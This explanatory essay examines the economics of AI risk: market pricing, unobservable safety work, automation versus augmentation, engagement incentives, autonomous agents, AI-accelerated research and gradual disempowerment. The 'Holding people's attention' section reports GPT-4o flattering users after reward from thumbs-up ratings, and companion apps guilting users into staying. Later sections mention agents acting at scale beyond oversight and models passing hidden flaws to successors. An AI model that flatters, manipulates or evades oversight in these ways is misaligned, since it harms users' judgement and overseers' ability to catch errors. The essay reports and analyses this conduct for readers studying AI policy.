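Some investors seem to respond to news about AI's risks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and measured how companies' shares moved with each type of coverage. The shares most sensitive to coverage of misinformation returned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known influences. The pattern did not hold for every type of risk. Heavy coverage of misinformation also tended to accompany clearer regulation, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of new rules rather than to the harm itself.

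New models also attract investors' attention. Shares that tend to rise with AI have outperformed others, and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that their advantage was stronger around major model releases. Researchers can't run the same test on a release that a developer quietly held back for safety reasons, because investors don't know when that happened.

Someone who owns shares in every large company has more reason to want safe AI than someone who owns shares only in Anthropic. If a model helped hackers destroy $500 billion of other companies' value, a pension fund with a stake in all of them would bear part of that loss. Such funds could press developers to be careful, but at Anthropic they would have to persuade the founders, who control most of the votes. The funds would also bear only part of the harm to people who own no shares.

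### Can anyone bet on extinction?

Some economists think that markets would reveal a serious risk of disaster if there were one. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that prices combine the views of many sophisticated investors who stand to lose money if they are wrong. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen challenges people who expect a catastrophe to buy puts, which are contracts that pay out when share prices fall. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he writes. (A short is a bet that a price will fall.)

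Nobody can collect on a bet on human extinction. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and every year she buys puts, which gain value when stock prices fall. If she is wrong, she loses what she paid. If she is right and the disaster comes without warning, she dies before she can collect. She profits only if other investors become frightened first and prices fall while she still has time to spend the money. She could therefore be right about AI and still lose her money because she misjudged when fear would spread.

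Cowen's argument works better for disasters that build up slowly or leave survivors. If AI systems caused one serious cyberattack after another, share prices would probably fall well before anything worse happened, and Maria would do well.

Many people who worry about AI also expect it to make a great deal of money first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says that they mostly gave him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia, and that it paid off. This advice was consistent with their beliefs, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful and then dangerous has a reason to own AI shares in the meantime.

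In a different bet, an optimist could give Maria $1,000 today, and she would repay $2,000 in ten years if everyone were still alive. But the optimist would want some assurance that she could repay. If she had to set aside $2,000 as security, she would have $1,000 less to spend before the disaster than if she had not bet.

Share prices are also a poor guide to how much investors fear extinction. Extinction would make every asset worthless, so fear of it gives an investor no reason to sell Anthropic shares and buy gold or a supermarket chain. That fear might instead make people save less, since they would be less likely to live to enjoy their savings. Someone who expected a 2% chance of extinction each year would want an interest rate about two percentage points higher to save.

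Long-term interest rates were high in September 2026, but GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* attributes this to energy costs, inflation and government borrowing. Katie Martin, in *كيف ينبغي للمستثمرين التحوط لمواجهة «كارثة الروبوتات»؟*, likewise thinks bond investors were more afraid of government deficits than of AI. She adds that fund managers tended to see AI developers' warnings as a strange kind of marketing. If most investors have dismissed the risk without studying it, market prices contain little information about its size.

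### Safety that customers can't check

Customers have good reason to pay for safety that they can observe and that protects them, but little reason to pay a developer to prevent rare harm to other people. Most couldn't tell whether the developer had done so.

| Safety work | Can a customer check it before buying? | Who suffers if it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions | Yes, in a trial | Mostly the customer |
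| Keeping customers' data private | Partly, through audits | The customer and the people in the data |
| Stopping a model from breaking into other companies | Hardly | Mostly strangers |
| Stopping a model from helping to design a virus | Hardly | Potentially everyone |

Even careful customers have trouble finding rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million tasks. A company that tried it on 10,000 tasks would have only a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and would probably conclude that the model was safe. If the developer's customers together ran a billion tasks a day, there would be about 1,000 failures a day.

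Some safety work protects both an AI supplier's customers and the public. Good security at the supplier keeps thieves away from a drug company's research data, and it can also stop them from stealing the model and removing its safeguards. The drug company will happily pay for that security. But if a filter against virus design keeps blocking its vaccine research, the company may well switch to a supplier with a weaker filter.

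## Which kinds of AI does the market pay for?

Customers also influence which AI products companies build. A company will build a product if buyers can pay for it and the company has a way to charge them. Many products that would do people more good lack either buyers who can pay or a way to charge them.

Sleeping sickness mostly affects people in poor parts of central Africa, and it kills almost everyone who goes untreated. The manufacturer of eflornithine, a drug for the disease, stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients had so little money. Production resumed in 2001 after a campaign by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières. By then the same compound was on sale in the United States as a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair.

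AI developers face similar arithmetic. Suppose a developer could build a tool that drafts documents for a bank or a cure for a parasite that kills 2,000 villagers a year. If the tool saves each of 2,000 bankers $5,000 worth of time a year, the bank will pay up to $10 million a year for it. The villagers' families might be able to pay $50 each, or $100,000 in total. Even if each life is valued at a modest $100,000, the cure would be worth $200 million a year, 20 times as much as the tool, but the developer would still earn 100 times as much from the bank.

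Anthropic's best customers closely resemble the bank. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Useful work can fail the second test even in rich countries. If an AI system discovered that a cheap old drug cured a common disease, any manufacturer could sell the drug, so the developer might earn almost nothing. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, while the rest went to everyone else. A company choosing between two projects compares only the value it can keep from each, so the project it prefers may be much worse for the public.

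### Replacing workers or helping them

A company that sells software to replace staff can work out its maximum price from the customer's wage bill. If a call centre pays $30 million a year in wages and a chatbot can do half the work, the seller can ask for almost $15 million a year. Software that helps the staff solve harder problems may be worth more, but callers get much of the benefit, and the call centre will struggle to measure the rest.

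Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist at Stanford, argues in *The Turing Trap* that developers, managers and politicians put too much effort into AI that imitates people. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece automating every job of the day, which would have given the Greeks plenty of pots and tunics but no modern medicine. He argues that AI that helps people do new things can add more value, and that workers keep their bargaining power when employers still need them.

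In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) worry most about machines that are only slightly better than the workers they replace. Automation takes tasks away from people, but it can also cut a business's costs enough that it grows and hires people for other tasks. A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker still takes away tasks but leads to hardly any of this hiring. Acemoglu and Restrepo would rather see AI that creates new work, such as software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil.

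Taxes can make AI profitable even when it costs more than the take-home pay of the worker it replaces. Suppose an employer pays $33 an hour for a clerk, who receives $25 after $8 in tax, and untaxed software would do the same job for $30. The employer saves $3 an hour by switching, but society uses $30 of resources on work that the clerk was willing to do for $25. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxed labour at 25.5–33.5% and equipment and software at only about 5%.

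Usage data suggest that businesses lean towards automation. Anthropic's Economic Index separates uses of Claude in which people hand over a whole task (automation) from those in which they work through it with the model. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software, compared with about half of use in the chat app. By November 2025, chat users were working with Claude slightly more often (52%) than handing tasks over (45%). The comparison is limited because businesses are most likely to connect their software to Claude for tasks they already want to automate. Automating a task also does not necessarily eliminate the job of the person who did it.

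Employers do buy tools that help workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among newer staff. But if the number of problems stays the same, a manager can handle them with 13% fewer agents. Whether such a tool helps workers or replaces them can therefore depend on whether the business is growing.

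### Holding people's attention

A chatbot company that wants users to come back can make its product more useful or more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, praise almost anything. One user posted a response in which the model congratulated them for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

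OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward to the model's training based on whether ChatGPT users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests found nothing wrong, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, so it went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The update was working commercially, since people in the trial had been more likely to come back each day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

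Public ridicule made OpenAI withdraw the update, so flattery was bad for business once people noticed it. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm and flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

People may not notice when a model flatters them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they trusted that model more and preferred it. A developer that relied on their ratings would train the model to flatter them more.

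Advertising gives a company another reason to prolong conversations. A user who sees adverts may bring in twice as much revenue if they double their use, whereas a subscriber who pays $20 a month would cost the company more and pay the same. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. One of its researchers, Zoë Hitzig, resigned over this and warned that the company risked copying social media's pursuit of engagement, according to The New Republic.

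OpenAI says that adverts don't affect ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't optimise for time spent. The second claim is hard to check. An engineer might pick the version of a model that brings more people back the next day without thinking about adverts, but the effect on users would be much the same as if adverts had been the reason.

The temptation to manipulate users is greatest for companion apps, which sell the relationship itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular apps. In 37% of them, the companion tried to stop the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty. In experiments with volunteers, the most effective of these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and some tactics made them more inclined to quit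 the app altogether. A company that expects to keep its customers for years has a reason to avoid manipulating them, but one that needs impressive user numbers before its next funding round may put short-term engagement first.

Children's attention is probably easier to hold than adults'. The New Republic notes that Meta's rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic and sexual" conversations with a child, as Reuters revealed in August 2025. Even Anthropic, which doesn't run adverts, told investors that the effects of regular AI use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood".

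### Agents that need less supervision

Supervision is often the most expensive part of using an AI agent. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour would need ten hours for a task. An agent can do it for $50 of computing, but the engineer then spends two hours checking the work, so the total is $250. If a better agent needed only 15 minutes of checking, the total would fall to $75. That improvement would save the customer $175, while giving the original agent away free would save only $50. The engineer could also oversee 32 such tasks in an eight-hour day instead of four.

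People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for problems. This kind of oversight works as long as a person can follow what the agent is doing.

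In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic describes future AI that controls laboratory equipment and robots and runs for weeks with little or no human intervention, according to The Business Times. Such AI would work faster than people do, so few people would read everything it produced in that time.

An unsupervised agent can build on a mistake for days before anyone notices. It also needs passwords, payment details or control of machinery to be useful, so its mistakes can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat window. Thousands of customers run copies of the same model, so one flaw can appear in every copy at once. Anthropic warns that such systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", Boston 25 News reports.

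Customers' demand for autonomy gives developers a financial reason to make agents safer in some ways. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time, so a developer that wants to sell longer tasks has to make its agents much more reliable. Developers also have a reason to prevent failures that customers will notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. But this demand does little to prevent failures that hurt only people other than the customer.

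IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the law on who pays for that damage is unsettled, and that Anthropic expects it could face claims even when a customer set up and supervised the agent. Developers will have a reason to limit what agents can do if courts make them pay, but if courts always blame the customer, developers can sell agents with fewer limits while others bear the risk.

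### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer that automates AI research can use the automated researcher itself. It doesn't need to persuade anyone to buy it, because the better model it helps build will bring in money later. The developer can also deny its competitors the benefit for as long as it keeps the method secret.

The advantage can grow quickly. If one of two equally good developers starts improving its models 1.9 times as fast as the other, after six months it would be more than five months ahead at the slower developer's pace. This makes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement plausible, although the claim is convenient for a company raising money. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded developers in several countries stop under the same conditions.

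The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own test scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that number uncertain, CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. If that share is right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

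Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a far higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and people tend to be bad at judging their own productivity. Still, both figures could be roughly right. If half of a project is spent waiting for training runs, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

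The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. Anthropic's index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR estimates that the true acceleration is between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People are using AI to do research faster, but METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

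Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might have helped others go faster. The second is a good safety reason, but the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

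METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI responsible for a substantial part of it. The August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the private version, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

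On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Its filing based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. Relying on a forecast is sensible here because test scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

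Faster research leaves less time to test each model. Anthropic acknowledges this in its prospectus, CBS News reports, and adds that a model could pass on flaws to its successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also expects enormous benefits for science and health care. The risk to outsiders comes mainly from the speed of research and the loss of human oversight, and the prices customers pay don't reflect either.

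### Benefits for people who pay little

The rule about paying customers is weaker for AI than for drugs, because one model can do many jobs. A developer may train a model for banks and programmers, then sell it cheaply to a clinic, since answering one more question costs very little.

Clinics in Nairobi have already used GPT-4o, a model that nobody trained for them and that they could never have paid to develop. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinicians who had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which warned them of possible mistakes, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The benefit is less certain than these percentages suggest, because patients did not recover measurably better and OpenAI helped run the study.

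Commercial AI has produced scientific results too. Google DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which researchers can use to study diseases that no drug company finds profitable to treat. But it held back the code for AlphaFold 3, which its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses to develop drugs. It released the code six months later, and only for non-commercial use.

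Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a target and a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, described in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. A larger trial would have to confirm this. The disease is common enough in rich countries to offer a good market for a drug.

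By October 2025, about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and most paid nothing. OpenAI could afford this partly because paying customers and investors covered the cost and some free users later subscribed. Adverts may tempt OpenAI to hold people's attention, but they could also keep the service free for people who can't afford $20 a month. Banning adverts might protect some users from manipulation but leave others without the product.

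Defensive uses of AI are promising, but they don't always have buyers. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA finished a contest for AI systems that repair free software, which hospitals and power companies depend on. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The volunteers who maintain such software often have no budget for security, so getting these systems built took millions of dollars in government prizes.

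### Getting protection first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on existential risks. The rationale is that people may be unable to stop a dangerous technology forever, but it should do less harm if the defence arrives first.

Suppose researchers are six years away from an AI tool that could help someone design a virus, and four years away from a cheap sensor that detects new viruses in sewage. Once the sensor is ready, cities would need three years to install it. The table compares what happens if AI doubles the speed of all research with what happens if extra money speeds up only the sensor.

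| | Virus tool exists | Sensors in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 6 | Year 7 | One year without protection |
| All research twice as fast | Year 3 | Year 5 | Two years without protection |
| Only sensor research twice as fast | Year 6 | Year 5 | Protection one year early |

Faster research makes things worse in the second row because AI doesn't help cities dig up their streets. This is a problem for the argument that better AI will supply its own defences. Better AI may well invent them sooner, but people still have to build factories, run trials and install updates.

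The market probably wouldn't produce what is in the third row by itself. A city benefits from its neighbours' pandemic sensors whether or not it pays for them, so each city has a reason to wait for others to buy them. Companies will pay for protection that covers only themselves, which is why private cybersecurity is a large industry and pandemic detection is not.

Protective technologies can also be hard to identify. A system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and a defender has to patch every important flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one. Research on vaccines can reveal how to make a virus more dangerous. The most useful projects are therefore those that help defenders much more than attackers, such as sensors that detect pathogens in sewage or software that writes and installs patches automatically.

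Developers could apply the idea to their automated researchers. OpenAI wants to have a system by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express. Such a system could find ways to control powerful models before anyone builds them, but only if its owner gives that work enough of the computing power that could otherwise go to improving the next product. Anthropic can now estimate how much AI has sped up its progress in capabilities, but it has published no comparable figure for safety.

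## What happens to people's interests if the economy no longer needs their labour?

An AI system that can do a researcher's job can probably do many others too. If AI eventually did nearly all jobs, governments and companies might lose much of their reason to treat people well, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

The argument has three premises:

- Governments and companies serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and purchases.
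- AI could eventually do almost all of the work, and do it more cheaply.
- Looking after people would then bring in less money, so governments and companies would do less of it.

The owner of a mine in a coal town may pay for a clinic because sick miners can't dig coal. Once machines dig the coal, the clinic no longer helps the owner make money, though the owner might keep it open out of kindness or because the law requires it. Perfectly aligned machines don't help the miners, because the machines work for the owner.

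### Oil wealth and gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Countries with a lot of oil often have worse governments and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse. One explanation is that a government funded by oil has little to gain from educating people it doesn't need to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, because it is also expensive to develop, belongs to a few owners and earns money without most people's help. They think AI could be worse, because oil eventually runs out and a government funded by it still needs human soldiers and clerks.

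Companies would also have less reason to treat workers well. Technology firms used to attract programmers with free meals and laundry because good programmers were hard to find. A firm that can rent an AI programmer by the minute would have no reason to offer those perks.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions can't run without people. For example, a government has to avoid angering its police too much because they may refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas armed drones controlled by AI might never refuse.

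In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most businesses therefore make things for people who earn their money at other businesses. If AI took over the work and nobody shared out the profits, most people would have less to spend, and businesses would make more of what AI companies and their owners wanted.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas that destroy their believers have rarely lasted, because they have needed living people to spread them. A cult that tells its members to stop eating, for example, soon dies out. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without living believers.

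People could lose power without anyone planning it. A company may replace its staff because its competitors have, and a government may automate its army because its enemies have. The result could be absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford food or land, or relative disempowerment, in which they stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Relative disempowerment may be harder to notice, because people could be getting richer as they lose influence.

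*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### An invented budget

Suppose a country's government collects $60 billion a year from taxes on wages, $20 billion from taxes on profits and other income from capital, and $20 billion from other taxes. Then AI halves total wages, which cuts the revenue from taxes on wages to $30 billion. If the extra profits go to AI companies abroad, the government loses 30% of its total revenue.

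If the profits stay in the country, income from capital rises from $120 billion to $210 billion. At the old tax rate of about 17%, the extra revenue makes up half of the loss. The government could make up the rest by raising the rate to 24%. If AI also doubled national income, the government would not need to raise the rate. The table shows revenue in billions of dollars, with other taxes held constant.

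| | Taxes on wages | Taxes on capital | Other taxes | Total | Share from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| Wages halve, profits go abroad | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 43% |
| Wages halve, profits stay | 30 | 35 | 20 | 85 | 35% |
| Profits stay, capital tax rises to 24% | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 | 30% |
| Profits stay, national income doubles, capital tax stays at 17% | 30 | 85 | 20 | 135 | 22% |

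In the last row, the government has more money than ever, but much less of it depends on how well its citizens do at work. Suppose better schools would cost $5 billion a year and raise everyone's wages by 10%. Before AI, they would bring in another $6 billion a year in tax and so pay for themselves. After AI, they would bring in only $3 billion. A government that cared about its citizens might still pay for the schools, but it would no longer have a financial reason to do so.

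The government would also have to please different people. If the owners of a fifth of the country's capital threatened to leave, the government would risk losing $4 billion before AI but $17 billion in the last row.

### What oil has done to governments

Oil money has had different effects in different countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

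Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats spend oil money on the public when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, faced an armed rebellion in the early 1970s. If AI makes revolts easier to detect and put down, as Drago and Laine expect, autocrats will have less to fear.

Norway is the most hopeful example. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people are among the best off in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that the United States would cope better with AI wealth than a dictatorship would.

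Norway is also an easier test than full automation would be. Most Norwegian adults work, and oil brings in only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs its taxpayers.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tracked countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found no general effect. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that oil began to make governments less democratic in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, AI's effect on democracy depends heavily on who receives its profits. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so governments would have to bargain with a few very large taxpayers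 rather than collect the profits as owners.

### Do people have to be useful to be treated well?

Pensioners do little paid work, yet most democracies spend a great deal on them. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Doing valuable work isn't enough to protect people. Enslaved people made American cotton planters rich, and the planters treated them brutally. Work gives people power mainly when they are free to refuse it, so legal and political rights may matter more than the comparison with oil suggests.

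Pensioners in a democracy have millions of workers on their side. If hardly anyone worked, most of voters' income would have to come from a small group of owners, who could spend part of their fortunes lobbying against redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution makes people dependent on the state. A government needs its citizens' cooperation when it depends on their taxes, but if it paid their living expenses instead, it could threaten to stop.

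People might use their votes before they lost much influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. But tens of millions of people who had recently lost their jobs could elect a government that taxed AI heavily or banned some uses of it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence voters and politicians, and each country would fear falling behind the others.

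### Would people still find paid work?

Economists have a standard reason to think people would still have work even if AI systems could do it better, called comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from operating. In the same way, people could do the work that was least valuable for AI systems to do.

Comparative advantage means that people will still have something to sell, but not that they can live on what it pays. Suppose a robot costs $100 an hour to hire and can check 25 houses for damp in that time, while a person can check five. That works out at $4 a house, so the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If the cost of the robot falls to $10 an hour, the person can earn at most $2. If robots are scarce and needed for more valuable work, hiring one might cost $500 an hour, and the person could earn $100.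 After the tractor arrived, horses could still pull carts, but the work no longer earned enough to cover their feed.

AI could also raise the cost of living. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Somebody earning $2 an hour might then have plenty of free entertainment but be unable to afford housing.

Some customers will pay for a person to do a job because they prefer a person to a machine. Parents, for example, may want a human teacher however good the software is. Drago and Laine reply that someone still has to pay the teacher, and that parents without jobs couldn't afford to, while a government that didn't need educated workers might choose not to.

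The owners of AI could pay her, though. If national income in the invented country rose tenfold, to $3 trillion, spending 6% of it on human teachers, nurses and musicians would match the old wage bill of $180 billion. Workers might live better than before because AI would have made many goods cheaper. But they would earn 6% of national income instead of 60%, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

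### Who would own the machines?

People who owned shares in AI companies could receive an income without working. The largest gains now go to very few people, such as Anthropic's founders, whose stake is worth nearly $150 billion.

Sharing out the ownership of one company would give each person little income. If 340 million Americans divided Anthropic equally at its early December value of $1.62 trillion, each would get about $4,800, and a 5% return would pay $240 a year. This is not a forecast, because AI companies would be worth far more if they replaced most workers. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is closer to the size per person that people would need. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, or roughly $9,000 per person, which is a useful supplement to a salary but not enough to replace one.

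People can also sell their shares. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money, and a small number of managers and investors gained control of much of Russian industry. A national fund that nobody can sell avoids this problem, but whoever runs the government controls the fund.

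Owning AI could bring power as well as money. If one company's systems ran a country's hospitals, electricity grid and army, the people who controlled the company could threaten to switch those systems off. Millions of small shareholders could do little about it if they didn't have enough votes to overrule those in control.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

AI has not replaced workers on anything like this scale. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). But unemployment fell because the workforce shrank, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Still, employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, more than one for every unemployed person.

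The clearest warning sign is the fall in young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compares more and less exposed occupations using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

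Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they use it as a helper. That pattern makes AI a plausible cause. But the gap narrows when the researchers account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and part of it appeared before ChatGPT. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

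Hiring also seems to have slowed in France. Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21–29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. However, IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that French vacancies in exposed occupations have fallen about as much for experienced people as for beginners. Either AI affects the two countries differently, or the claim that it mainly reduces hiring of beginners is wrong.

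Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American businesses. About two-thirds of the businesses said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI, but only two had eliminated a role through automation and dismissed somebody as a result, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). All 58 were Anthropic's customers, so they are hardly typical, but their answers help explain how AI could reduce hiring without causing many layoffs.

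Other researchers find little or no effect on employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café still counts as employed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

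The Canadian figures fit less well with the idea that AI is shutting young people out of work. Between late 2022 and August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15–29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Something other than AI was probably making it hard for young Canadians to find jobs.

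AI may also change who gets hired without reducing total employment. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied employment records from 41 countries. They found that junior employees became a smaller share of the workforce at companies that adopted AI, mainly because those companies increased their number of senior employees.

People who lose jobs exposed to AI seem to have a harder time finding new ones. Goldman Sachs estimates that since 2025 they have taken about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). The bank inferred who had lost a job to AI from their occupation, their industry and whether the employer had abolished the post, because the official survey doesn't record this.

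Companies' own announcements are weaker evidence. US employers blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then jumped to 20,992 in November. AI's abilities can't have changed that erratically. A company cutting jobs after a bad year may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising.

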